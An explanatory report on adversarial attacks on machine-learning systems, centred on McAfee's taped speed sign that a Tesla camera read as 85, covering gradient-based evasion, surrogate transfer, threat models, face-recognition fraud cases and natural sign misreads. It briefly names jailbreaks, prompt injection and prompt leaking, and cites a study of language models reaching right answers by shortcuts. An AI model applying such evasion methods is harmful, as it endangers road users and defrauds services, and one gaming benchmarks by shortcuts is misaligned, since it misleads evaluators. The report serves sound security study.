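# Model hacking: how researchers study attacks on machine-learning systems in the physical world

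## What model hacking means and what it covers

Model hacking is the study of how an adversary could make a machine-learning system go wrong. In its best-known case, researchers at the security company McAfee put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed limit sign, and the camera in a 2016 Tesla read the limit as 85. The cruise control took its speed from the sign, so the car began to accelerate, and the driver braked.

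The term is McAfee's as well. On 19 February 2020 the company published two blog posts, eight seconds apart by their timestamps. McAfee's *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking* (2020), by Steve Povolny and Celeste Fralick, introduces the phrase as a new coinage and surveys the field. McAfee's *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by Povolny and Shivangee Trivedi, is the account of the car. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems, the cameras, radars and software that help a human driver.)

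Neither post keeps to one definition of "model hacking". Povolny and Fralick first offer it as an easier name for adversarial machine learning, the research field that studies and designs attacks on AI models. A paragraph later, they use it as another name for what specialists call a "black box" attack, in which the attacker knows nothing about how the model works. That would limit the term to one part of the field. Their first example, a doctored picture of a penguin, doesn't fit this narrower definition because they made it with full knowledge of the model. They also count tampering with training data as model hacking, and most of the experiments they report concern Android malware.

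Povolny and Trivedi first define model hacking as "the study of how adversaries could target and evade artificial intelligence". They also equate it with adversarial machine learning, and later define it as exploiting weaknesses "universally present in machine learning algorithms". "Universally" overstates the evidence. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE, more carefully describes the fragility as appearing "across many architectures and tasks". McAfee's own team found that a newer version of the same camera did not seem to misread the altered signs, though it called that testing very limited.

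The posts agree on the broadest meaning of the term but apply it to different things. One covers pictures of penguins, malware and corrupted training data, while the other deals with a roadside object and a product that people had already bought. From here on, this report uses "model hacking" in the second sense, to mean causing errors in a finished model through its inputs, mainly by changing what the system's sensors detect in the physical world. It discusses malware and purely digital pictures only where they help explain physical attacks.

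Specialists already called the field "adversarial machine learning", the term MIT Technology Review gave in March 2019 when it reported a talk by Dawn Song, a professor at UC Berkeley, in *How malevolent machine learning could derail AI* (2019). Journalists took up McAfee's shorter phrase. The car website Jalopnik, in *Test Confirms A Tesla Can Be Fooled Into Speeding*, quoted the definition but broadened it, remarking that the "adversaries" could as easily be vandals, rust or ordinary wear. TechRadar's *Smart cars could be hijacked via AI hacking* wrongly said that model hacking could completely override the software of cars on sale. McAfee's team had altered a sign and left the car's software alone. Fralick kept using the phrase in its broad sense. The blurb for her talk, Dataiku's *Are You Vulnerable to Adversarial Machine Learning?* (2020), applies it to attacks on both training data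 and finished models.

After that, "model hacking" seems to have remained largely a McAfee term. IEEE notes that NIST, the US standards institute, used the heading "adversarial machine learning" when it set out a vocabulary for these attacks in 2025. Policy writers have used looser words. In December 2020 CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote of "hacking AI" and of machine learning cybersecurity. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, simply warns that attackers can construct inputs that produce results they control. For chatbots, the usual term is "prompt hacking". *SoK* (2024), a survey of such attacks, divides them into jailbreaks (getting a model past its safety rules), prompt injection (giving it instructions that did not come from its operator) and prompt leaking (extracting its hidden instructions).

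Recent papers also use "hacking" for something a model does. *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, published in August 2026, examines language models that reach the correct answer to a science question by a shortcut, and puts the rate of such hacks between 16% and 42% depending on the benchmark. In a current text, "model hacking" may therefore refer to this behavior or to the unrelated practice of attacking a model, for example by putting tape on a sign.

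### From pixels to a wrong answer

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and gives a score to each label on a fixed list. It receives the picture as numbers. For example, a grey image 100 pixels wide and 100 high is a list of 10,000 numbers, which might range from 0 for black to 1 for white. The classifier combines these with its weights, the internal numbers adjusted during training, to compute the scores, and it picks the label with the highest score. A last step usually rescales the scores so that they add up to 100%, and people call the highest one the model's confidence. This confidence only compares the labels on the list, so a classifier whose list contains only road signs will label a photograph of a penguin as some road sign, and may do so with high confidence.

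The simplest classifier is a linear one, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Here is a toy version with four pixels and two labels.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Score for "35" | Score for "85" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for "35" | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Weights for "85" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | | |
| Original picture | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | **2.0** | 1.5 |
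| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | **2.3** | 1.8 |
| Every pixel changed by 0.1, in chosen directions | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.7 | **1.8** |
| Pixel 1 darker by 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 | **1.5** |

The original picture scores 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.4 = 2.0 for "35" and 1 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.5 for "85", so "35" wins by 0.5, with a confidence of about 62% under the usual rescaling. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 raises both scores equally, so the gap stays at 0.5. An attacker who knows the weights can instead darken the two pixels that count for "35" and brighten the two that count for "85", again by 0.1 each. Each pixel changes by the same amount as before, but "85" now wins with a confidence of about 52%.

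Whether the attack can succeed depends on the difference between the two sets of weights, which for these four pixels is 2, −1, 1 and −2. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε can move the gap by at most ε times the sum of those differences, ignoring minus signs. Here that is 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, slightly more than the 0.5 needed to close the gap.

In the four-pixel example, the attack changes each pixel by a tenth of the brightness range, which is visible. In a larger picture, much smaller changes can be enough. Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a difference of 0.05 in one direction or the other, and the attacker may change each pixel by only 0.01, which a person would hardly see. The designed change moves the gap by 10,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and typically moves the gap by about 0.05, a hundred times less (the ratio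 is the square root of the number of pixels). A classifier can therefore tolerate a good deal of dirt and grain and still fail on a faint pattern that somebody computed for it.

The change in the last row of the table is more like a strip of tape. It alters one pixel a lot and leaves the rest as they were, and "85" again scores highest. The pixel's position matters, since brightening pixel 2 by the same 0.3 would leave "35" ahead by 2.0 to 1.8. An attacker at a roadside can't adjust every pixel in a camera's view by a hundredth, so physical attacks tend to make a large change to a small area.

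Real classifiers are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers and are not linear. Close to any given picture, though, a linear approximation often works well enough to attack them. The place of the toy's weights goes to the gradient, a list showing how much a slight brightening of each pixel would raise the model's error on that picture. The fast gradient sign method, one of the standard techniques that IEEE lists, moves every pixel by the same small ε in whichever direction the gradient indicates:

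altered picture = original picture + ε × sign(gradient of the error)

This is the third picture from the toy example on a larger scale. Projected gradient descent, a stronger related method, takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. The linear explanation is only an approximation, and researchers have proposed other explanations for why networks are so fragile.

All of this assumes that the image has already been cropped to the sign. A car's camera captures a whole street, and a detector has to find the sign in it. The detector proposes many boxes across the scene, gives each a label and a score, and discards those that score below a threshold. It can therefore fail in ways that a classifier cannot, by missing a sign that is there or boxing one that is not. Traffic sign recognition (TSR), the car function that detects and reads road signs through a camera, has to find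 signs and classify them, so a sticker that fools a classifier on a cropped photograph defeats only the second step. Researchers have attacked both kinds of model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) mentions printed stop signs that fooled classifiers as well as demonstrations against YOLO v2 and Faster R-CNN, two widely used detectors.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen to make a model err. The intention is part of the definition, so a sign that has merely faded is not an adversarial example, even if a model misreads it in the same way.

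Evasion uses adversarial examples against a finished model. Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker slips corrupted samples into the training data so that the model learns something its owner did not want. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, describe a poisoning attack called model hijacking, which is easily confused with McAfee's term, model hacking. The attacker disguises the planted samples to look like the model's ordinary training data. The hijacked model still does its original job almost as well as before, but its owner may be blamed for an illegal or unethical service that it now also provides. Evasion and poisoning can look alike on the street, because a common form of poisoning, the backdoor, teaches a model to misread anything that bears a particular mark, which could be a sticker on a sign. The difference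 is whether the attacker interfered with the training. McAfee's researchers did not interfere with the training of the Tesla's camera, so their attack was evasion.

Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. McAfee's penguin is an example. After small changes to the pixels, the classifier scored the bird as a desktop computer with 85.54% confidence in one version and as a frying pan with 93.07% in another, according to the caption in *Introduction and Application of Model Hacking*, a post archived on the site of Trellix, another security company.

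McAfee's malware test shows the same thing without images. The team built a four-layer neural network that classified Android apps by about 1,500 features, such as whether an app makes a particular call to the operating system. The researchers then used a method that looks for the few features with the most influence on the output, much as the attacker in the toy example would pick pixel 1. The network had flagged one malicious app with 91% confidence, but after the researchers added two such calls, it classified the app as harmless with 100% confidence. Changing fewer than ten features got malware past the network nearly every time.

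In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the system's internals and sees at most its outputs. Attackers of commercial products are normally in this position. Researchers usually work around it with a surrogate (McAfee writes "substitute"), a model they own and use in place of the target. They design adversarial examples on the surrogate, with full knowledge of its internals, and then try them on the target. Examples that also fool the target are said to transfer. McAfee cites a 2016 experiment by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues in which examples designed on a nearest-neighbour classifier fooled a support vector machine, a quite different type of model, 82.16% of the time. In McAfee's own trial, a detector that had caught 92% of the Android malware caught almost none when given examples designed on a substitute model.

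Povolny and Fralick conclude from these two results that black-box attacks are "highly successful", but the results prove only that they can be. Both come from models in a laboratory, and the first is the figure for a single pair of models. According to the post about the car, an attack will transfer so long as the features the two systems rely on are "similar enough". Nobody outside the manufacturer knows which features a closed camera relies on, so this condition can explain a failed transfer afterwards but is little help in predicting one.

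An attack is targeted if it aims at one particular wrong answer, and untargeted if any wrong answer will do. In the toy example, which has only two labels, there is no difference. With dozens of labels, a targeted attack is usually harder, because the attacker has to push a chosen label above all the others as well as pull the right one down. It is also more worrying on a road, because the attacker can aim for a dangerous mistake, such as reading 35 as 85 rather than as 30. McAfee's researchers call their result on the car targeted, but they do not report having picked 85 in advance, and one of their targeted attacks in the laboratory had turned a 35 into a 45. The car result may therefore not have been targeted in this sense.

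A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, such as a stop sign, and an appearing attack makes it detect an object that is not there. The taped speed limit sign is an example of neither, because the camera detected the sign but misread the number.

### Work before the term

Attacks on learning systems began before researchers tried them on images. In January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed at a spam conference at MIT that one learning filter could work out which words would get a message past another. Modern research began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues found, in IEEE's summary, that changes imperceptible to humans could make a neural network give a completely wrong answer with high confidence. In December 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this weakness to the networks' linear behavior and introduced the fast gradient sign method. Until then, attackers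 altered image data inside the computer. In 2016, Alexey Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered pictures, photographed the prints with a phone and found that a classifier still got many of the photographs wrong. A July 2017 paper, which McAfee's team later set out to reproduce, extended the attacks to road signs. The same month, Jiajun Lu and colleagues questioned the threat in *No Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*. Povolny and Fralick count fewer than 50 articles on the subject in 2014 and more than 1,500 in 2020, though their post dates from February, so the 2020 figure must be a running total or an estimate. They also note that nobody had yet documented such an attack outside research.

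## What a deliberate attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, and what resources they have. A car's sign-recognition system might withstand a teenager with a marker pen but fail against an engineer who owns the same model of car, so calling it "secure" means little without specifying the attacker.

Researchers divide threat models in different ways. The seven parts used here come mostly from three works. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) treated attack and defence as a game and asked which rules a real attacker would have to obey. In *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) compared what researchers study with what companies see. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (2025) provides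 the current standard vocabulary.

### The parts of a threat model

The attacker's goal determines what counts as success. NIST sorts goals into three classes: preventing a system from giving timely service (an availability breakdown), making it produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker (an integrity violation) and extracting information it should keep private (a privacy compromise). Someone who alters a speed sign is attempting an integrity violation. Gilmer and colleagues count an attack as successful if the system mislabels an input, but they add that studying labelling errors may miss something important about a system if the attacker has an easier route that doesn't need them. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a case in which researchers made real self-driving cars stop for a "phantom", a human figure with no depth. The attack worked even though the cars responded as their developers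 intended them to respond to a person.

An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box, and NIST calls anything in between "gray-box", such as knowing a model's architecture but not its weights. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper whose black-box attacker had no data for building a surrogate model and another whose black-box attacker already had trained models for the same task. They propose replacing the box terms with perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. An attacker who knew every weight in a car's sign classifier, but not how the car processes the camera's picture before classifying it, would have only limited knowledge of the system.

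The attacker is also assumed to have access to the object or the sensor. An attacker who can alter a sign has what NIST calls testing data control, the power to change what a finished model receives. Query access, the power to submit inputs and see the answers, is a separate capability, and anyone who buys a car that uses the model has it. Some attackers target the sensor instead of the object. Jiang (2023) interfered with the signal that carries the picture inside a camera, using a prototype that cost less than $40.

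Threat models differ most in how they limit the attacker's changes, and Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels. At the strictest level, the attacker receives a starting picture and may change it only in ways that no person could detect. A content-preserving change may be obvious as long as the content survives. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the video because viewers will put up with it. A non-suspicious input has no fixed starting point and only has to look genuine, like a disguise that a banned visitor wears to walk past guards. A content-constrained input must carry particular content, such as the advertisement in a spam message. At the loosest level, a thief alone with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face scanner.

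How much an attacker needs to hide depends on who is present and whether they support or oppose the attack. The viewers of the pirated match are accomplices, the guards are opponents, and drivers passing a sign are mostly indifferent. The attacker also has to decide how long the attack must stay hidden, which for a sign could be one afternoon or several months.

An attack takes materials, time and skill, and the attacker risks arrest. The number of attempts also matters, because a black-box attacker learns by trying. According to NIST, recent methods typically evade a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries, some using the model's confidence scores and others only its final label. The owner of a car that shows the speed limit on its dashboard sees only the label, and has to alter a sign and drive past it for each query. A thousand such drives would take a lot of work, which is one reason to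 prepare the attack on a surrogate model.

Here is the whole list for one imagined attacker, who wants cars to misread a roadside 35 mph sign.

| Part | A person altering a roadside speed sign |
|---|---|
| Goal | Cars with traffic sign recognition read a much higher limit and speed up. Human drivers still read 35. |
| Knowledge | Published research and the makes of car that use the road. Nothing about the weights or the training data. |
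| Access | The face of the sign, for a few minutes. No access to the cars, their software or their cameras. |
| Limits on the change | The number must stay readable to people. The effect must survive changes in distance, angle, light and weather. |
| Concealment | Nobody should find the sign odd enough to report. Nobody will compare it closely with an untouched one. |
| Cost | Cheap materials. Much more for skill, preparation, a suitable car to practise on and the risk of being caught. |
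| Attempts | Many in private, on a surrogate or the practice car. Few at the roadside, where the attacker may never learn what a passing car displayed. |

Changing one entry can change the whole problem. If the attacker doesn't care what human drivers see, most of the difficulty disappears.

### The rule that the change must stay small

Most research on defences has used a much shorter threat model. The attacker receives a correctly labelled picture, may alter it by a limited amount, and looks for the alteration that does the most damage:

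max over |d| ≤ e of loss(f(x + d), y)

Here x is the original picture, y is its correct label and f is the model. The change to the picture is d, which has one number for each pixel, and its size |d| may not exceed the limit e. The loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. The fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent are two ways to search for the d that makes the loss largest. A defence's score is the share of test pictures that the model still labels correctly after the d found by the search is added.

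Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, with minor variations, in well over fifty papers. Much of the rules' appeal comes from their history. Szegedy's discovery was striking because the altered pictures looked the same as the originals, and a limit on the size of the change made that observation measurable. The limit also means that nobody has to relabel the altered pictures. If a change is too small to turn a 35 into anything else, the right label is still 35, so a computer can check millions of pictures. Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy meant the small-change problem as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues judge that it hasn't, since the best solutions train directly against the chosen measure of size and seem to give little protection against other kinds of change.

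The size of a change depends on how one measures it. The table compares three changes to a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Change | Largest change to any pixel | Straight-line distance | Pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel altered by 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |
| Tape that turns 100 white pixels black | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| One-pixel-wide black and white stripes, shifted sideways by one pixel | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

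The straight-line distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The tape is the largest possible change by the first measure but the smallest of the three by the last. The shifted stripes are the largest change, or tied for largest, by every measure, although a person would see the same stripes as before. Gilmer and colleagues similarly point out that shifting an ordinary photograph by one pixel makes a large numerical change that is hard to see.

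The toy classifier in the previous section shows that a guarantee under this rule covers only the changes the rule permits. Changing each of its four pixels by at most e can move the gap between "35" and "85" by at most 6 × e. If e is 0.08, an attacker can move the gap by at most 0.48, which is less than the 0.5 they need. The classifier's owner could therefore prove that no permitted change fools it on this picture. But darkening pixel 1 by 0.3, the toy's version of a strip of tape, would still turn the 35 into an 85.

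For real networks, even the guarantee is hard to get, because the most damaging change an attacker is allowed to make is generally too hard to compute exactly. Researchers instead run a search and report the worst change it finds. A weak search misses more damaging changes, which makes a defence look stronger than it is. Three papers by different combinations of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their inventors had reported.

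### Why not just knock the sign down?

Papers on defences often justify the small-change rule with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars run through it. Gilmer and colleagues ask why such an attacker would bother with subtlety instead of putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of a different sign or knocking it over. Knocking it over works from every camera angle and in any light, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. The best-known altered stop signs in the research literature broke the rule anyway, because they carried large, visible stickers. Signs also blow over, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing one even when nobody is attacking it.

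This objection is hard to answer for an attack that hides a stop sign, but it needs some adjustment for the speed sign. An attacker could not make a car read 85 by knocking over a 35 mph sign, but could by covering it with a well-printed 85. That also requires no machine learning, and the camera would be reading the sign correctly. So the assumption that an attacker makes only small changes needs some further reason, and there are several candidates.

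The attacker is usually assumed to want concealment, because a driver who notices something wrong with a sign may slow down or report it. Gilmer and colleagues say that how much observers notice depends on how long they have and whether they are looking for differences. Drivers see a sign for a few seconds and have no earlier picture of it for comparison, so the attacker only needs a sign that arouses no suspicion. An ordinary-looking sticker may be enough, even though it changes some pixels by more than a strict per-pixel limit would allow.

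The attacker may also want to be able to deny the act. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack can offer better deniability. But an attack is easier to deny when the change looks accidental, and a small change may not. A scrap of tape could pass for a prank, while a professionally printed false number could not. A sign on the ground after a windy night is the easiest to explain, since the wind could have blown it down. A subtle change also doesn't protect an attacker who is seen making it.

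A better reason to alter a sign subtly is that the attack can work repeatedly. Road crews will replace a fallen sign, while a subtle alteration might stay up for weeks and affect every vulnerable car that passes. That would matter to someone waiting for one particular car or hoping to cause many incidents. But the longer the alteration stays up, the more weather conditions, car models and software versions it has to work in. An attacker who fixes a pattern to a public signpost also commits to it before the defender responds. Gilmer and colleagues point out that when the attacker has to commit first, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a new model on them.

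The strongest reason to alter a sign subtly is that the attacker may want to harm machines and leave human drivers alone. A missing stop sign endangers everybody at the junction, and covering a sign with a bag or giving it a false number would also affect human drivers. A sign that people read correctly but one manufacturer's cameras misread would suit somebody who wanted to embarrass that manufacturer, or to cause a crash that looked like the car's own fault. This reason fails wherever a person checks the machine's answer, as a driver watching the road does. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a proposal for licence plates altered to fool traffic cameras. A misread plate could send the ticket to a stranger, who would contest it, and a human reviewer would then look at the photograph. The owner would do better to obscure the plate for both people and cameras.

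Even where this last reason holds, the attacker only has to preserve the content, so that people still read 35. Defences built for small changes may be useless against such an attack. Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Nobody had yet broken that defence within its own limit on pixel changes, but the defended model got every picture wrong when the researchers altered the background freely and left the digits readable. In a second test, they drew a line across each picture at a random angle. This required no knowledge of the model, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

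Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagreed with part of it. He regards work on small changes as useful basic research that may later matter for security. He also objected to judging a model's security by how many errors it makes on ordinary test pictures, because an attacker cares more about whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method finds errors of that kind. His argument leaves open whether an attacker at a roadside would have to keep changes small.

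### What attackers pay for

Four years later, Apruzzese and colleagues measured the gap between research and practice. In the 2019, 2020 and 2021 proceedings of four leading security conferences, they found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 72% concerned attacks and 52% considered evasion. 89% studied only neural networks, and 63% tested on images, compared with 5% on malware, phishing or network intrusion. Only 20% experimented on real systems, and 27% did not mention economics at all.

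The survey left out conferences on machine learning and on vehicles, so the percentages describe only academic security research. Apruzzese and colleagues also say that the individual papers are sound, but they criticize the blind spots that appear when so many researchers make the same choices.

Their remedy is to build threat models around cost. A designer first compares what an attacker would gain from an attack with what it would cost, to estimate roughly how likely the attack is. Likelihood and potential damage together give the risk. The designer then considers whether reducing that risk justifies the expense of a countermeasure, its upkeep and any loss of accuracy. An expensive defence may not be worthwhile against an attack that would do terrible damage but that nobody has a reason to mount.

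Researchers who do measure an attack's cost often count queries, but a 2021 contest shows why that can mislead. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages (imitations of real websites that collect passwords) and seven detectors to get them past. Four teams succeeded with every page against every detector. The winners used 320 queries, the runners-up 343, the third-placed entrant 608 and the fourth team 9,982. But the winners were two specialists who finished on the last of the contest's 42 days, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and was done by day 12. The fourth team automated its queries, which probably took little human effort. The dates overstate the winners' labour, since they spent part of the time waiting to see how others did. Even so, ranking the attacks by the cost of paying these people would give quite a different order.

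The omission is worse for an attack on a speed sign, because the tape costs almost nothing and a study that reported only materials would make the attack look nearly free. McAfee's version also required professional researchers, models to practise on and access to the right car. Someone copying a published result would avoid much of that expense, so publication can lower the cost of an attack. The attacker's benefit is harder to see, because altering a sign earns nothing directly, unlike successful phishing or benefits fraud.

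### Cases outside research

In February 2020 McAfee's researchers knew of no documented attack of this kind outside research. That year the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022 nearly a third of cyberattacks would involve poisoned data, stolen models or adversarial examples. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports, and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". They found no sign of attacks on the scale Gartner predicted, but a keyword search is a crude test because a reporter covering a fraud may use neither phrase.

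They then asked a security company for its records. In July 2022 the company's phishing detector, which combines several image classifiers, marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers examined about 4,600 of these pages, stopping when they had found 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The tricks were simple. The name of the imitated company was in a different style on 25 pages, its logo was blurred on 23 and cropped on 20, and some pages combined several methods. Phishers have used such tricks against text-reading software for decades.

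NIST counts all 100 as adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues are more careful, and say that nobody can prove how an attacker arrived at a given image without asking the attacker. Their sample also contains only pages the detector was unsure about, so a computed attack that made the detector confidently wrong would never have reached the analysts' queue.

The same episode appears in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE still updates. According to its entry, the altered logos got past the component that compares a page's appearance with known brands, but other components caught the pages, so the phishers succeeded at the model level but not at the system level.

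MITRE labels each case as an incident or an exercise, a distinction missing from much writing on the subject. The clearest incidents involve face recognition and money. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. He obtained forged driving licences with stolen identities and photographs of himself in wigs, then sent the verification company ID.me a selfie in the matching wig. Dozens of claims succeeded, and he collected at least $3.4 million. In 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. Both MITRE and NIST class the case as evasion of a model, but the software correctly matched two photographs of the same man, and the failure was in accepting the forged licence.

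Many others also tried to fool ID.me. According to NIST, in the second half of 2020 the company detected more than 80,000 attempts to get past its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people. That figure includes only the attempts the company noticed, so it doesn't show how many others succeeded.

AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records a larger fraud in China. From 2018 onwards, two people got into the Shanghai government's tax system and used it to send invoices from a shell company, collecting $77 million. MITRE describes this as an adversarial attack on a face recognition system. According to PromptRiskDB's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System*, a copy of MITRE's case record, the attackers used a virtual camera app to feed a generated video straight to the service. This was also evasion, but it changed nothing in the physical world.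 Wang (2023), in *The Living Dead*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, mentions a 2019 case in which two young men got past a local bank's face recognition and opened 76 fake accounts.

The tax fraud and the bank case both began before McAfee's statement. They contradict it if "such an attack" covers any deception of a deployed model, but not if it means a pattern that someone computed from a model's gradients and placed in front of a sensor, because none of these frauds used one.

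The catalogue does contain a pattern of that second kind. MITRE's own team computed one on a surrogate model, printed it and used it to make a commercial face identification service misidentify one person as another. MITRE lists this as an exercise. PromptRiskDB gives MITRE's maturity rating for the physical countermeasures technique as "demonstrated". Other techniques in the catalogue are rated "realized".

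Attacks on road signs are less prominent in this record than their fame suggests. NIST opens its 2025 taxonomy by mentioning "well-known cases" in which altered images made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes and made classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, but it names no incident on a public road. Its examples of prominent real-world evasion attacks involve face recognition, phishing pages and malware, and it adds that the malware examples were researchers' demonstrations. Fraud leaves payments that investigators can trace back to a disguise such as a wig, but if a taped sign briefly made one passing car speed up and the driver braked, there might be nothing to report.

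## Vandalism, wear and clutter as causes of the same errors

Cars show the wrong speed limit every day without anyone trying to fool them. In 2026 Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove three cars for just over 4,500 miles and checked the dashboard whenever the limit changed. According to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*, the best car, a BMW i5, was wrong at about one change in ten, and the worst, an MG ZS, at about one in four. These figures include both camera errors and errors in the cars' stored maps.

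A sign-recognition model receives only pixels, so a dark bar across a digit affects its scores in the same way whether the bar is a twig or a researcher's tape. A wrong reading is therefore no evidence of an attack, and anyone who claims that a designed change fooled a car has to show that ordinary causes would not have done the same. Those causes range from unintended ones, such as sunlight, to damage aimed at the camera.

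### Fading and dirt

Sunlight bleaches a sign, so black digits turn grey and a red border turns pink. In the camera's picture, the digits' pixel values move closer to those of the background. This loss of contrast may lower the sign's score below the detector's threshold. Since fading weakens all the strokes of a digit about equally, it is more likely to make the model miss the sign than misread the number.

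Dirt hides parts of the camera's picture. Mud on a sign affects every car that passes, but if the mud is on a car's windscreen, only that car is affected, at every sign, until somebody cleans it off. A tester can often tell where the mud is by driving a second car past the same sign.

Wear can also be invisible by day. Road signs have a surface that reflects headlight beams back towards the vehicle, and when it ages, a sign that looks fine at noon may look dark at night. Darkness is a problem for cameras even without such wear. iMOVE Australia's *ZOE1 Road Infrastructure Readiness Study* (2020) used a car with multiple cameras and adapted open-source software to survey 1,200 km of urban and rural roads. The software correctly detected about 40% of signs by day and 20% at night.

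Those poor results are probably due more to the software than to the signs. Austroads, the association of Australian and New Zealand road authorities, tried two systems in a road audit. One program, using recorded video, found only 49% of the speed signs that human surveyors had found. Equipment from Mobileye, the maker of the camera in McAfee's Tesla, found 99%, though on a smaller sample of the roads. According to iMOVE Australia's summary of the audit, 6% of Queensland's signs were in poor condition and 7% of its speed signs were obscured. Both shares were high compared with other regions, but far too low to explain how a program could miss half the signs.

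The audit covered 8,000 signs on 25,000 km of freeways and highways, where signs are usually big and well kept. This was less than 2% of the network, according to Austroads' *Infrastructure Changes to Support Automated Vehicles on Rural and Metropolitan Highways* (2019). NTRO (2019), an Australian transport research body, reported the audit's conclusion that machines can read speed limit signs reliably if the signs are in the correct position.

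To measure what dirt or rain does by itself, researchers need pictures in which nothing else changes. On real roads, rain also brings darker skies and spray. Temel, Chen and AlRegib (2019), in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, criticised existing collections for this reason and offered one with labelled conditions, including a dirty lens, haze, snow, blur and rain. Simply adding difficult conditions to the training data did not necessarily improve sign recognition, according to *CURE-TSR* (2017), which describes a related collection.

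Pictures of real damage are scarce. *Rethinking Infrastructure Inspection as Image Difference Classification* (2026) takes 970 photographs from the inspection records of National Highways, which runs England's main roads, and pairs them with pictures of the same signs undamaged. The faces of 184 signs were loose or detached, but only 20 had been vandalised. *MFL-YOLO* (2023) used 503 damaged signs from China and expanded them to 2,165 pictures by flipping, cropping and similar edits. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) used 706 damaged signs, 300 of which were made by adding artificial effects such as fading, graffiti, dents or leaves to pictures.

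These three collections are meant for maintenance software, which has to find signs that need repair, and a sign can need repair long before a car misreads it. The collections don't measure how often damage to a sign makes a car misread the speed limit, and 20 vandalised signs would be too few to estimate the rate of a rare error.

### Leaves, glare and partial cover

A branch in front of a sign can hide part of the number, so that 100 looks like 10. More often, the part still visible doesn't look enough like a sign, and the detector misses it.

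*Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021) reports the best measurements of partial cover, from a test at the University of Zagreb. The researchers borrowed 17 cars from 14 brands, most of them built in 2020, and drove them past seven new signs on a campus road. Four signs gave speed limits and three prohibited overtaking. They tested the signs unaltered and then altered in eight ways with paper and graffiti. Each car made one pass in each condition, which gave 119 chances to read a sign per condition. The table gives the results, including a few percentages calculated from the published ones.

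| What the researchers did to the signs | Correct | Wrong | Not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% | 5% | 22% |
| Covered the red border in black | 59% | 5% | 36% |
| Made small changes to the symbols, version 1 | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| Made small changes to the symbols, version 2 | 4% | 14% | 82% |
| Hid the last digit, or hid or mirrored the car symbols | 34% | 3% | 63% |
| Covered half the sign (three versions) | under 1% | under 1% | 98–100% |
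| Put graffiti over the symbols | 0% | 0–2% | 98–100% |

Covering half of a sign almost always made the cars miss it, and a thick branch would probably have the same effect. Many of the signs that cars failed to recognise in the first row were overtaking signs, which some of the cars don't display at all. But 5% of the readings of new, clean, unaltered signs in sunshine were wrong, and in one case a car mistook 90 for 30.

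The researchers made only one pass per condition, so they can't tell whether a car would repeat its mistake. They regard their setting as a best case because the weather was dry, the cars drove slowly and there was no other traffic.

Glare removes information from an image. A camera's sensor can record only so much light, so a very bright area comes out as pure white. If the sun washes out both a sign's digits and their background, all those pixels have the same value and no later processing can recover the number. *GLARE* (2022) presents 2,157 pictures of signs in sun glare around Orlando, Florida, and reports that the glare noticeably affected the detectors tested on them.

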